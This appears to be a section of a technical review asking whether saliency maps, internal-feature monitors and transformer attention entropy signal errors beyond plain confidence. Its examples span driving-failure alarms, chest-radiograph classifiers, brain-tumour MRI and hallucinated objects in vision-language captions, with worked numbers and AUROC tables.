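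In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested unfamiliarity and error separately, using a network's internal features instead of saliency maps. The network maps the lanes around the car from recordings of real roads. A score for the features' unfamiliarity predicted large errors in the lane map with an AUROC of 0.729. A classifier trained on past errors reached 0.773 with the same features. Unfamiliarity is therefore a fair guide to error in this case, but it leaves out some of the information in the features.

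### From the simulator to the road

DAVE-2's task in the simulator was to stay in its lane at a constant speed, so we can learn little from its failures there about driving among pedestrians, traffic lights or other cars. The alarms also never changed what the car did, so the experiments don't show that three seconds, or about 40 metres at that speed, would have been enough for a driver to take over.

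Precision would also be far lower on real roads, because failures are much rarer there. Suppose one second in 10,000 precedes a failure, which is still one failure about every three hours. An alarm with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would sound about 500 times in 10,000 seconds, with at most one correct alarm. An expected false-alarm rate of 0.1%, as for the ensembles, would reduce this to about 11 alarms. That rate holds only in conditions like those used to set the threshold, and SelfOracle's false alarms tripled when the weather changed.

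Later work has moved to simulators with traffic and largely away from saliency maps. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) used the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to find near misses in CARLA, an urban simulator, and then altered those moments slightly to provoke collisions. This exposed 38% more failures than altering moments selected with SelfOracle. The method is meant for testing before deployment, so the result doesn't measure how well either approach would warn a driver.

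Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a warning system for larger networks in CARLA. It uses the network's internal features for other road users, the car's own plan and the road layout. It learns which features precede failures from recorded examples, including collisions and running red lights. For the network DriveTransformer, the system achieved an AUROC of 0.833 on frames within two seconds of a failure, compared with 0.715 for a simpler monitor that measures how much the car's recent plans and controls fluctuate.

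With the threshold set so that 5% of safe frames raised an alarm, both monitors warned of only about half of the failures. The new system gave an average of 0.7 seconds' warning, counting missed failures as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. The share of failures caught is far below ThirdEye's 98%, even though Liang and colleagues trained their monitor on examples of failure. The two results come from different networks and tasks, but they suggest that leaving a closed track is much easier to anticipate than an accident in traffic.

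Real recordings rarely contain crashes, so studies that use them have to define failure differently. In a second experiment, Advani and colleagues counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. The planning network's internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.868. However, a monitor that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features brought no clear improvement. ThirdEye's evaluation included no baseline of this kind, so its saliency maps may have contained little information beyond what the car's speed and steering already provided.

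## Do saliency maps catch wrong classifications that confidence misses?

In a test on more than 300,000 decisions about chest radiographs, adding a saliency score to the network's confidence barely improved error detection. Some smaller studies report that maps look different when a classifier is wrong, but these studies don't establish whether the maps reveal errors that confidence misses.

### What a map has to add

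A signal can detect errors well on its own and still add no information to confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 decisions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 40 are wrong. One saliency method produces a scattered map only when the confidence is 0.6, and always does so then. It flags 40 of the 50 errors, but the confidence alone would flag the same ones. Another method produces a scattered map for half of the wrong decisions and a fifth of the right ones at both confidence levels, so it helps distinguish wrong decisions from right ones made with the same confidence.

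| Signal | AUROC for errors, alone | AUROC combined with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 | – |
| Map that scatters whenever confidence is low | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Map that scatters for half of the errors at any confidence | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The second map is much more useful alongside the confidence score, although the first is better at detecting wrong classifications on its own. The first map adds nothing to the confidence score because it only repeats the same information.

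Combining confidence with the saliency signal also has to improve error detection on new data. To test this, a researcher can fit two error detectors to the same labelled decisions, one using confidence alone and the other using both confidence and the saliency signal. The researcher then compares the detectors, without refitting them, on decisions from another source. The saliency signal adds useful information if the second detector is better at ranking the new errors above the correct decisions.

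### Chest radiographs from three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test for a classifier used at a new hospital. They trained two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, to recognise findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested the networks on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

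Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of a radiograph and a possible finding. A network flags a finding when the probability it assigns exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

The main confidence score was the decision margin, measured in log-odds. A second score measured how closely the network's probabilities agreed for a radiograph and its mirror image. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses:

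- Maps of the same finding concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps of wrong flags concentrate less on the chest than maps of correct flags.
- Adding this concentration to the confidence scores improves error detection at a new hospital.

They measured concentration by anatomical enrichment. A separate network outlines the lungs and heart, and software expands the outline into a single chest region. Enrichment is then

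$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total score, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1, and a map entirely inside this region would have an enrichment of 2. Dividing by the region's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If another hospital crops its images so that the chest fills 70% of them, even a uniform map would have 70% of its score there.

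Enrichment is a coarse measure, though, because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as high as one that highlights the correct lung. For DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of the flags had a Grad-CAM map with an enrichment below 1, so the measure could rarely show that this network was relying on regions outside the chest.

### Enrichment against the decision margin

Correct flags are the positive cases in the AUROCs below. The "combined" columns come from two detectors fitted on NIH data. The first uses the margin and mirror agreement, and the second adds enrichment. All enrichment scores here come from Grad-CAM.

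| Network and site | Enrichment | Margin | Mirror agreement | Combined, without enrichment | Combined, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
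| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment performed close to chance in every case except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. The largest gain from adding enrichment was 0.0048, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated among flags, so redundancy does not explain this result. Enrichment added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was correct. The class activation map identity implies that a confident flag needs strong evidence somewhere in the map. In wrong flags, as in correct ones, that evidence usually lies in the chest.

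Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and Chapagai and colleagues think that some of the flags counted as wrong are real findings that the labels missed. Such labelling mistakes would make any error signal look weaker. But the margin still reached about 0.65 with the same labels, and radiologists labelled the images from Stanford and Hanoi directly.

The maps differed between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment across all flags barely changed, but it fell for five of the six findings compared at Stanford and four of the ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, while in Hanoi they became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could perhaps use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but the shifts do not show which decisions are wrong or whether decisions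 have become less reliable.

### Why the relation reversed

In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC of DenseNet-121's error detector from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, among flags with similar margins and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to rate them as slightly more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were right more often, so this adjustment went in the wrong direction. Enrichment scores from LIME and SHAP changed in the same way between the two sites, which makes a quirk of Grad-CAM an unlikely cause.

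A different mix of findings can produce such a reversal even if the maps contain no information about errors within any one finding. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, has 1.4. Two hospitals each produce 100 flags of each kind:

| | Heart: right, wrong | Infiltration: right, wrong | AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
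| Hospital 1 | 30, 70 | 50, 50 | 0.40 |
| Hospital 2 | 60, 40 | 20, 80 | 0.71 |

Enrichment looks misleading at the first hospital and informative at the second, but it doesn't distinguish correct heart flags from incorrect ones at either. The real data resemble this example. When Chapagai and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each finding, DenseNet-121's median was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. They conclude that much of the reversal probably reflects which findings the network flagged and how often its flags for each finding were wrong.

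When the detector was refitted on labeled decisions from Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain of 0.009 for flags was within the range of chance. For DenseNet-121, simply selecting flags by margin worked better than selecting them by enrichment. Keeping the half of the Hanoi flags with the largest margins cut the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50%.

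### Missed findings

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the network missed. Perhaps unexpectedly, DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it missed a finding than when it correctly reported nothing. This held for 65% of such pairs at NIH, 70% at Stanford and 78% in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, where the network detected real evidence but too little to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, because a near miss also has a probability close to the threshold.

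With the detector fitted at NIH, enrichment therefore raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. Refitting it on local labels produced clearer gains:

| Network and site | AUROC of the margin for missed findings | Gain from enrichment after local refitting |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.697 | 0.030 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.585 | 0.052 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.842 | 0.024 |

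These gains are the study's best evidence for saliency maps, but they come from an analysis added after the planned one and require labelled images from the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues argue that a hospital with such labels should use them to retune its thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected only one of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), although it still ranked patients with edema above those without it fairly well (AUROC 0.83). The 120 undetected cases made up a fifth of its missed findings there, and a lower threshold would have caught many of them without saliency maps.

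### A test of location

The study measures where a saliency map lies, not how much it changes under perturbation, so it does not refute the claim that unstable maps reveal errors. A map can stay on the chest while it shifts from one lung to the other, and enrichment would not reflect the shift.

A researcher could use the same data to test distortion. Chapagai and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for each radiograph and its mirror image, flipped the second map back and averaged the two. Comparing the two maps instead would give a distortion score for every decision. The researcher could then add that score to the margin and mirror agreement, as Chapagai and colleagues did with enrichment.

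### Scattered maps on brain scans

One study of brain tumours offers some support for saliency maps. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 to sort MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumor". The maps concentrated on the tumour when the networks made confident, correct decisions about tumours, but tended to scatter across the image or shift away from the tumour when the networks were wrong.

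Sharma did not quantify how well scattered saliency maps identify wrong decisions. The study reports no scatter score, no count of scattered maps among right and wrong decisions, and no AUROC for the maps. All eight maps it shows come from confident, correct decisions. The observation is a reason to run an experiment, but we can't tell from it how often a scattered map would be a false alarm.

The study's measured results are for entropy, calculated from 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes. Deferring the most uncertain 5% of scans to a radiologist raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%. On a test set of 1,112 scans, that means deferring about 56 and reducing errors from roughly 41 to 21.

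According to Sharma, the errors with scattered maps are the same cases that have high entropy. If so, the maps merely repeat the confidence score, like the first signal in the example of 200 decisions. A map that scattered on the 21 or so errors that entropy missed would be valuable, even if it looked no different on the errors the radiologist would see anyway.

### Explanations that need more pixels

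Another approach counts the pixels an explanation needs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use formal verification to find a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the predicted class however the other pixels vary within a small limit. The set is minimal, meaning that letting any one of its pixels vary too would break the guarantee.

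For a small network that reads handwritten digits of 784 pixels, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A linear example shows why. Suppose an image has ten pixels and the predicted class leads by 4.5 logits. If each free pixel can reduce the lead by at most 1, the program can free four pixels and must fix the other six. With a lead of 8.5, it can free eight and fix only two. Less confident decisions therefore tend to need larger explanations.

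An explanation's size can also provide information that confidence doesn't. If each free pixel can reduce the lead by 2, a lead of 4.5 allows only two free pixels, so the explanation grows from six pixels to eight while the confidence stays the same. Size is more relevant to this report than enrichment because it reflects how easily a perturbation could overturn the decision, but it doesn't measure a change in a saliency map.

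Wu and colleagues tested size as an error signal on digits and traffic signs, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for each. They describe it as competitive with the highest class probability. A classifier that used both size and confidence told right predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs. We would need to compare these figures with those of the same classifier trained on confidence alone to learn what size contributed.

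As with the driving alarms, precision would be much lower in practice, where errors are rarer than in these balanced samples. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time, and a detector correctly identifies 82% of the network's right predictions and 82% of its wrong ones. Among 1,000 images, the detector would catch 49 of the 60 errors and raise 169 false alarms.

A threshold on size may not transfer to new data either. On digits that Wu and colleagues had altered with an adversarial attack, even correct predictions needed 466 pixels on average, more than wrong predictions on the original digits. A threshold between 177 and 399 pixels would therefore flag many correct predictions on the altered digits. The method is also slow, taking about four minutes per image for a small convolutional network that classified 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs.

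### Wrong reasons and wrong answers

A saliency map could expose a decision that rests on the wrong part of the image, whether or not the answer is correct. A network can make such a decision with high confidence. Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023) call these decisions aberrant in *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*. Their example is a network that predicts a fracture because of a foreign object in an animal's X-ray. The prediction is aberrant even if the animal has a fracture elsewhere.

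One study used 3,970 veterinary radiographs and an existing classifier for limb fractures. For each image, software cropped the area that Grad-CAM highlighted. A second network turned the crop and its map into a list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour method sorted the results into six clusters. Expert radiologists then reviewed highlighted areas that poorly matched the marked fractures. They judged 81% of the predictions in one cluster aberrant and 25% in another, but fewer than 5% in each of the other four.

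The original classifier detected fractures with a precision of 76.8%. In the four clusters with few aberrant predictions, precision ranged from 91.8% to 100%. Recall fell by 7.2%. For the cluster with 25% aberrant predictions, the paper gives a precision of 91.5% in one place and 0% in another. If 91.5% is correct, discarding that cluster would throw away mostly real fractures.

Some of the gain may have little to do with saliency. The second network received a crop of the radiograph as well as the map, and Tersol Montserrat and colleagues fine-tuned it with labelled examples, so it acts partly as a second fracture classifier. The study also has no comparison with simply discarding the least confident predictions, which would normally raise precision too. A fair comparison would discard the same number of predictions by each method. SignalPET, a company that uses AI to read veterinary radiographs,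 supported the study and owns the data.

### Detecting classes that the network never learned

*GAIA* (2023) uses the gradients behind saliency maps to detect images from unknown classes. It starts from the observation that maps for such images tend to be messy, and proposes two ways to measure abnormality in the gradients themselves.

One version, GAIA-Z, counts gradients that are not zero. Familiar images produce many zero gradients, while images from unknown classes produce far fewer. It calculates the share of nonzero gradients in each feature map, squares the shares, adds them and takes the square root. Three feature maps with shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give a score of 0.56. Shares of 0.75, 0.75 and 1 give 1.46, so that image looks more unfamiliar.

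The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient of each feature map, the same kind of quantity that Grad-CAM uses as a weight. These averages contain more extreme values for images from unknown classes. GAIA-A combines the gradients for all classes, not just the predicted one, and scales them by the average gradient at the last layer.

These are some of the average AUROCs for separating known from unknown classes:

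| Training images | Highest class probability | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.895 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.743 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.919 |

GAIA beat confidence by a wide margin in all three rows. On ImageNet, a method that alters the network's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.934, slightly better than GAIA-A. When GAIA-A used only the gradients for the predicted class, its AUROC on ImageNet fell to 0.781, just below confidence. The gradients behind an ordinary Grad-CAM map for the predicted class may therefore be much less useful for this task than GAIA's headline results suggest. *GAIA* also reports weaker performance on vision transformers.

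GAIA catches only one kind of error, the kind a network makes whenever it classifies an image from a class it never learned. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images belong to unknown classes and the network misclassifies 40 of the other 950. A perfect detector of unknown classes would catch the 50 but might do no better than chance at separating the 40 other errors from correct classifications. The chest radiograph study by Chapagai and colleagues examined errors like those 40, because its networks had learned every finding they were tested on.

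### How hard confidence is to beat

Detectors built for unfamiliar images often do worse than plain confidence at finding misclassified images from known classes. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) make this point about several methods that measure how unusual a network's internal features are. They also explain what the highest class probability misses and propose a detector that captures it.

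A classifier's last layer turns many features into class scores, and confidence, the highest class probability, reduces those scores to one number. Suppose a two-class network has features $a$ and $b$, and the logits are $2a$ and 0. An image with $a = 2$ gets a confidence of 0.98 whatever the value of $b$. If $b$ was between 0 and 1 throughout training and is now 50, the image is clearly unusual, but the confidence is still 0.98. ViT-B/16 has 768 features in its last layer. Near any given image, small changes to these features affect confidence along only one direction, and the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave confidence the same to a first approximation.

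A saliency map can miss the same features that confidence misses. In a network like DenseNet-121, a feature that the last layer ignores has no effect on the class score, so it doesn't appear in the Grad-CAM map either. The map adds only the location of the evidence that does affect the score.

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, uses information that confidence leaves out. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance between the remaining features and those of training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. It sets the relative weights of the two using ordinary validation images and keeps them fixed when the images change.

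They tested this on five networks with many kinds of altered or unusual photographs, for a total of 385 combinations. On their main measure, based on the risk-coverage curve, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of them. The gains were smaller for artificial corruptions than for natural changes, such as new photographs that are unusually hard to classify. This suggests that under artificial corruption, confidence already captures most of what these features reveal about errors. It does not show that confidence catches most errors, since both may miss some.

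The gains also depended on how good the network's confidence score already was. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture, the one with the weaker confidence score gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. Shin and Kim designed CANARY, so their comparison is not a neutral benchmark. CANARY's low risk of doing harm is also partly built in, because its validation procedure can give confidence nearly all of the weight.

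Testing a score on its own can be misleading. In their experiments, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance score alone. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the same information.

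By this reasoning, a saliency signal should be most likely to help where confidence is weak and the images differ naturally from the training data. The chest radiographs met both conditions, since they came from new hospitals and the margin's AUROC for wrong flags was only between 0.61 and 0.69. Enrichment still added almost nothing.

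## Do a transformer's attention weights show when it is unsure?

Spread-out attention is weak evidence that a transformer is unsure. It has helped researchers detect objects that a model invented in a caption and choose which part of a scene to inspect next. But in some networks, it mainly reflects the size of an object. Its main advantage is that it takes little computation, because attention weights don't require gradients, unlike the Grad-CAM maps of vision transformers in the chest radiograph study.

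### From attention weights to entropy

Each attention head in a transformer computes its own weights by applying softmax to the match scores between tokens. If an image has four patches with equal scores, each patch gets a weight of 0.25. If the scores are 4.57, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, because $e^{4.57}$ is about 97 and $e^0$ is 1.

Attention entropy is calculated from the attention weights with the same formula as the entropy of class probabilities. Equal weights over four patches give the maximum, 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits.

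A transformer's attention can become more diffuse without affecting its decision, because the weights only determine how a head mixes the patches' value vectors. If four patches have identical value vectors, any attention weights produce the same mixture, so the entropy of the weights can rise from 0.24 to 2 bits with no effect on the decision. This is a problem for the hypothesis that diffuse attention means doubt, which assumes that a network is expected to draw mostly on the relevant patch if it has found it and a little on every patch if it hasn't.

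*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that attention entropy in language models correlates only weakly with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and concluded that the two are not interchangeable.

### Small objects and wide roads

Attention entropy can also depend on the size of an object. In *AttEntropy*, Lis, Rottmann and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that label every pixel of an image, including a version of SETR trained on street scenes. Patches on a small, distinct object attended mostly to that object, while patches on the road attended to the whole road. If attention is uniform within each region, entropy depends only on the region's area, so a patch on an object of four patches has an entropy of 2 bits and a patch on a road of 1,024 patches has 10 bits.

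The small objects were obstacles of kinds that SETR had not learned, so the network had good reason to be unsure about them, yet their entropy was low. Lis and colleagues used this low entropy to find obstacles. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall:

| Signal | Lost and Found | Road Obstacles 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Low attention entropy, SETR | 73.0% | 71.3% |
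| Highest class probability | 30.1% | 15.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8% | 4.9% |

Attention entropy located unfamiliar objects much better than two standard uncertainty estimates, but the relationship was the opposite of the one hypothesized. It worked less well for grey rocks on a grey lunar surface, where average precision was 34.7%, so an object's visual distinctness matters as well as its size. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) treats the entropy of a patch's attention as an estimate of the patch's importance, a third interpretation of the same quantity.

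### Grouping attention by image segment

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, try to remove the effect of size. They study vision-language models, which write text about images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. For each object word in a caption, their method works as follows:

1. Take the word's attention weights for the image patches in one head and rescale them to sum to 1.
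2. Divide the image into classes, such as "dog" and "sofa", with a separate segmentation network, and assign each patch to the class that covers most of it.
3. Add up the attention within each class.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals and divide it by the maximum for that number of classes. The result, called SAE, runs from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply 1 − SAE by the attention mass, which is the total attention that the word gives to the image before rescaling.
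6. Average this product over the middle layers and all heads. A low average suggests that the model invented the object.

Suppose an image has four patches, two showing a dog, one a sofa and one a wall:

| Attention to dog, dog, sofa, wall | Patch entropy | Class totals | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 bits | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.95 |

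Grouping the patches makes attention to the whole dog count as focused, but SAE still depends on how much of the image each class covers. If attention is uniform, SAE is 0.47 for an image that is 90% grass and 10% dog, and 1 for an image that is half grass and half dog. SAE also doesn't measure whether the class matches the word. If the model writes "fork" with all its attention on the table, SAE is 0.

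Song and colleagues tested the combined score from step 6 on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B generated for 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The score's AUROC for separating real from invented objects was 0.766 for the 7B model and 0.757 for the 13B model. It also did better than four estimates based on the model's output: entropy, highest probability, margin and an energy score calculated from the logits. They show the results for these four only as curves, without AUROCs.

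Much of this advantage might come from how much attention a word gives to the image rather than how widely that attention is spread. VAR, the strongest competing method, measures only the amount. Its AUROCs were 0.749 and 0.747, and the combined score improved on them by less than 0.02. Song and colleagues give no AUROC for SAE alone.

### Invented objects come late in a caption

There is an even simpler way to detect invented objects, because they tend to appear late in a caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested the position of a word as a baseline on 5,000 COCO photographs. They did not test SAE, but they did test attention mass and output entropy on the same two models:

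| Study | Signal | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | VAR (attention mass) | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| Song and colleagues | Attention mass × (1 − SAE) | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| Chen and colleagues | Output entropy | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention mass | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Chen and colleagues | Word position | 0.834 | 0.832 |

The two studies used different samples, and Chen and colleagues counted only the first mention of each object, so we can compare scores only within each study. Even so, a detector that uses no information from the image did better than attention mass.

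Chen and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a blank grey image while keeping the caption. For the 13B model, attention mass still detected invented objects almost as well as before, but output entropy dropped to chance or below. When they asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, so that invented objects came earlier, attention mass performed close to chance.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that position can even reverse the apparent relation between attention and errors. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects received more attention on average than invented ones. But at most positions in the caption, invented objects received at least as much as real ones. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen:

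| | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share that is early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

These results concern the amount of attention rather than its spread, but Song and colleagues' score multiplies the two. Spread can also depend on position. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that in a robot controller that plans 50 actions at a time, attention entropy rises over the later actions before levelling off. Song and colleagues did not use word position as a baseline, so we don't know how much SAE adds beyond position.

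### Choosing where to look next

Attention entropy can also guide a camera with a narrow field of view. Pardyl, Rypeść and colleagues (2023), in *Active Visual Exploration Based on Attention-Map Entropy*, used a masked autoencoder, a transformer that fills in the missing parts of an image. Given the patches seen so far, the method sums each unseen patch's attention entropy over all heads in the last decoder layer and inspects the patch with the highest total. In their example, one patch has the weights (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), which give an entropy of 0.47 bits, and another has (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which give 1.97 bits. The method inspects the second, on the assumption that the model is less certain about it.

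They compared this with choosing glimpses at random and from a checkerboard pattern that prevents overlap. With eight glimpses covering a quarter of the image, the results were:

| Task | Random | Checkerboard | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, panoramas | 32.8 | 32.0 | 29.8 |
| Reconstruction error, COCO photographs | 38.3 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| Classification accuracy, panoramas | 72.4% | 70.1% | 73.4% |

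Entropy gave the best result in each row, but on the COCO photographs it was barely better than the checkerboard, so most of its gain over random glimpses there may come from avoiding overlap. These results show that high-entropy patches are often worth inspecting, but not that the network reconstructs those patches worst, which would be more direct evidence of uncertainty.

In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) showed the whole image to DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, to obtain an attention map. They then revealed the image in ten steps, starting with the area around the highest attention weight, and classified the visible part after each step. They measured certainty as 1 minus the ratio of the class probabilities' entropy to its maximum possible value.

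Certainty rose sharply when the classification first became correct, continued to rise as more of the image appeared, and levelled off near its value for the full image. It was higher when attention determined which areas appeared than when the areas were random. This analysis covered only images that the model classified correctly when given them in full, so it can't show whether low certainty indicates errors on full images.

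Dallain and colleagues also expected that images with concentrated attention would need fewer steps, but the relationship was weak. Some images with low attention entropy needed many steps, possibly because the object's surroundings mattered, and some with high entropy needed only a few. They conclude that entropy does not reliably predict how much of an image the model needs to see.

### Patches that attract attention in every image

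Some tokens receive a large share of attention even though they contain little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls them attention sinks and notes that in vision transformers they are often background patches. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that vision-language models have two kinds of sink, one from the image encoder and one from the language model, and that both are largely independent of the input.

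A sink can hide the difference between focused and diffuse attention. Suppose the first of four patches is a sink:

| Attention weights | Entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.09, 0, 0 | 0.44 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

Both entropies are low when the sink is included. After we remove it and rescale the remaining weights, the first row is completely focused and the second is as diffuse as possible. Song and colleagues rescale over the image patches, which removes sinks in the text but not in the image.

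*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes this problem in a household robot. The same grid cells lit up in every frame from all three cameras, whatever the cameras showed. The cause was a few unusually large position embeddings, the vectors that encode each patch's location. The developers added registers, which are extra tokens that can absorb such attention, and other learned sinks. In an example from the new model, attention followed the bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for.

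### Which layer and which head?

The choice of layers can change the result substantially. Lis and colleagues tested layers on an artificial picture of a circle on a textured background and kept those where the background's entropy was at least 20% higher than the circle's. For DPT, another transformer in their study, this raised average precision on Lost and Found from 32.7% with all layers to 57.0%. But this procedure selects layers that show the size effect, so they may be a poor choice for measuring doubt.

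In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Song and colleagues found the largest gap between real and invented objects in the middle layers. They also used SAE to adjust the model's attention while it generated captions. Adjusting the middle layers lowered the share of captions containing an invented object from 47.9% to 24.2%, compared with 31.8% for the early layers and 29.7% for the late ones. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present, with recall falling from 78.1% to 68.2%.

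Entropy also depends on how researchers combine heads. If one head has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0, 0), each head has an entropy of 0, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), has an entropy of 1 bit. Lis and colleagues average the weights first, while Song and colleagues and Pardyl and colleagues compute entropy separately for each head, so the first method would rate this attention as more diffuse than the other two would.

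Disagreement between attention heads may indicate that a model is unsure. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that it is associated with less certain word predictions and more invented objects. For question answering, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes an entropy for each head, then either averages the entropies or trains a regression to learn which heads predict a correct answer.

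### What attention entropy predicts

The meaning of high entropy changes with the task:

| Task | What attention entropy predicted |
|---|---|
| Finding obstacles | Low entropy marked small, distinct objects, including unfamiliar ones |
| Exploring an image | High entropy marked unseen patches that were useful to inspect |
| Classifying a partly visible image | High entropy went with slightly more steps before a correct answer |
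| Checking a caption | High entropy between segments, combined with low attention mass, marked invented objects |

Only the caption result links attention entropy to wrong outputs and compares it with the model's output uncertainty. To test whether entropy itself indicates doubt, researchers would have to compare real and invented objects that are similar in size, appear at the same position in the caption and have the same output probability.
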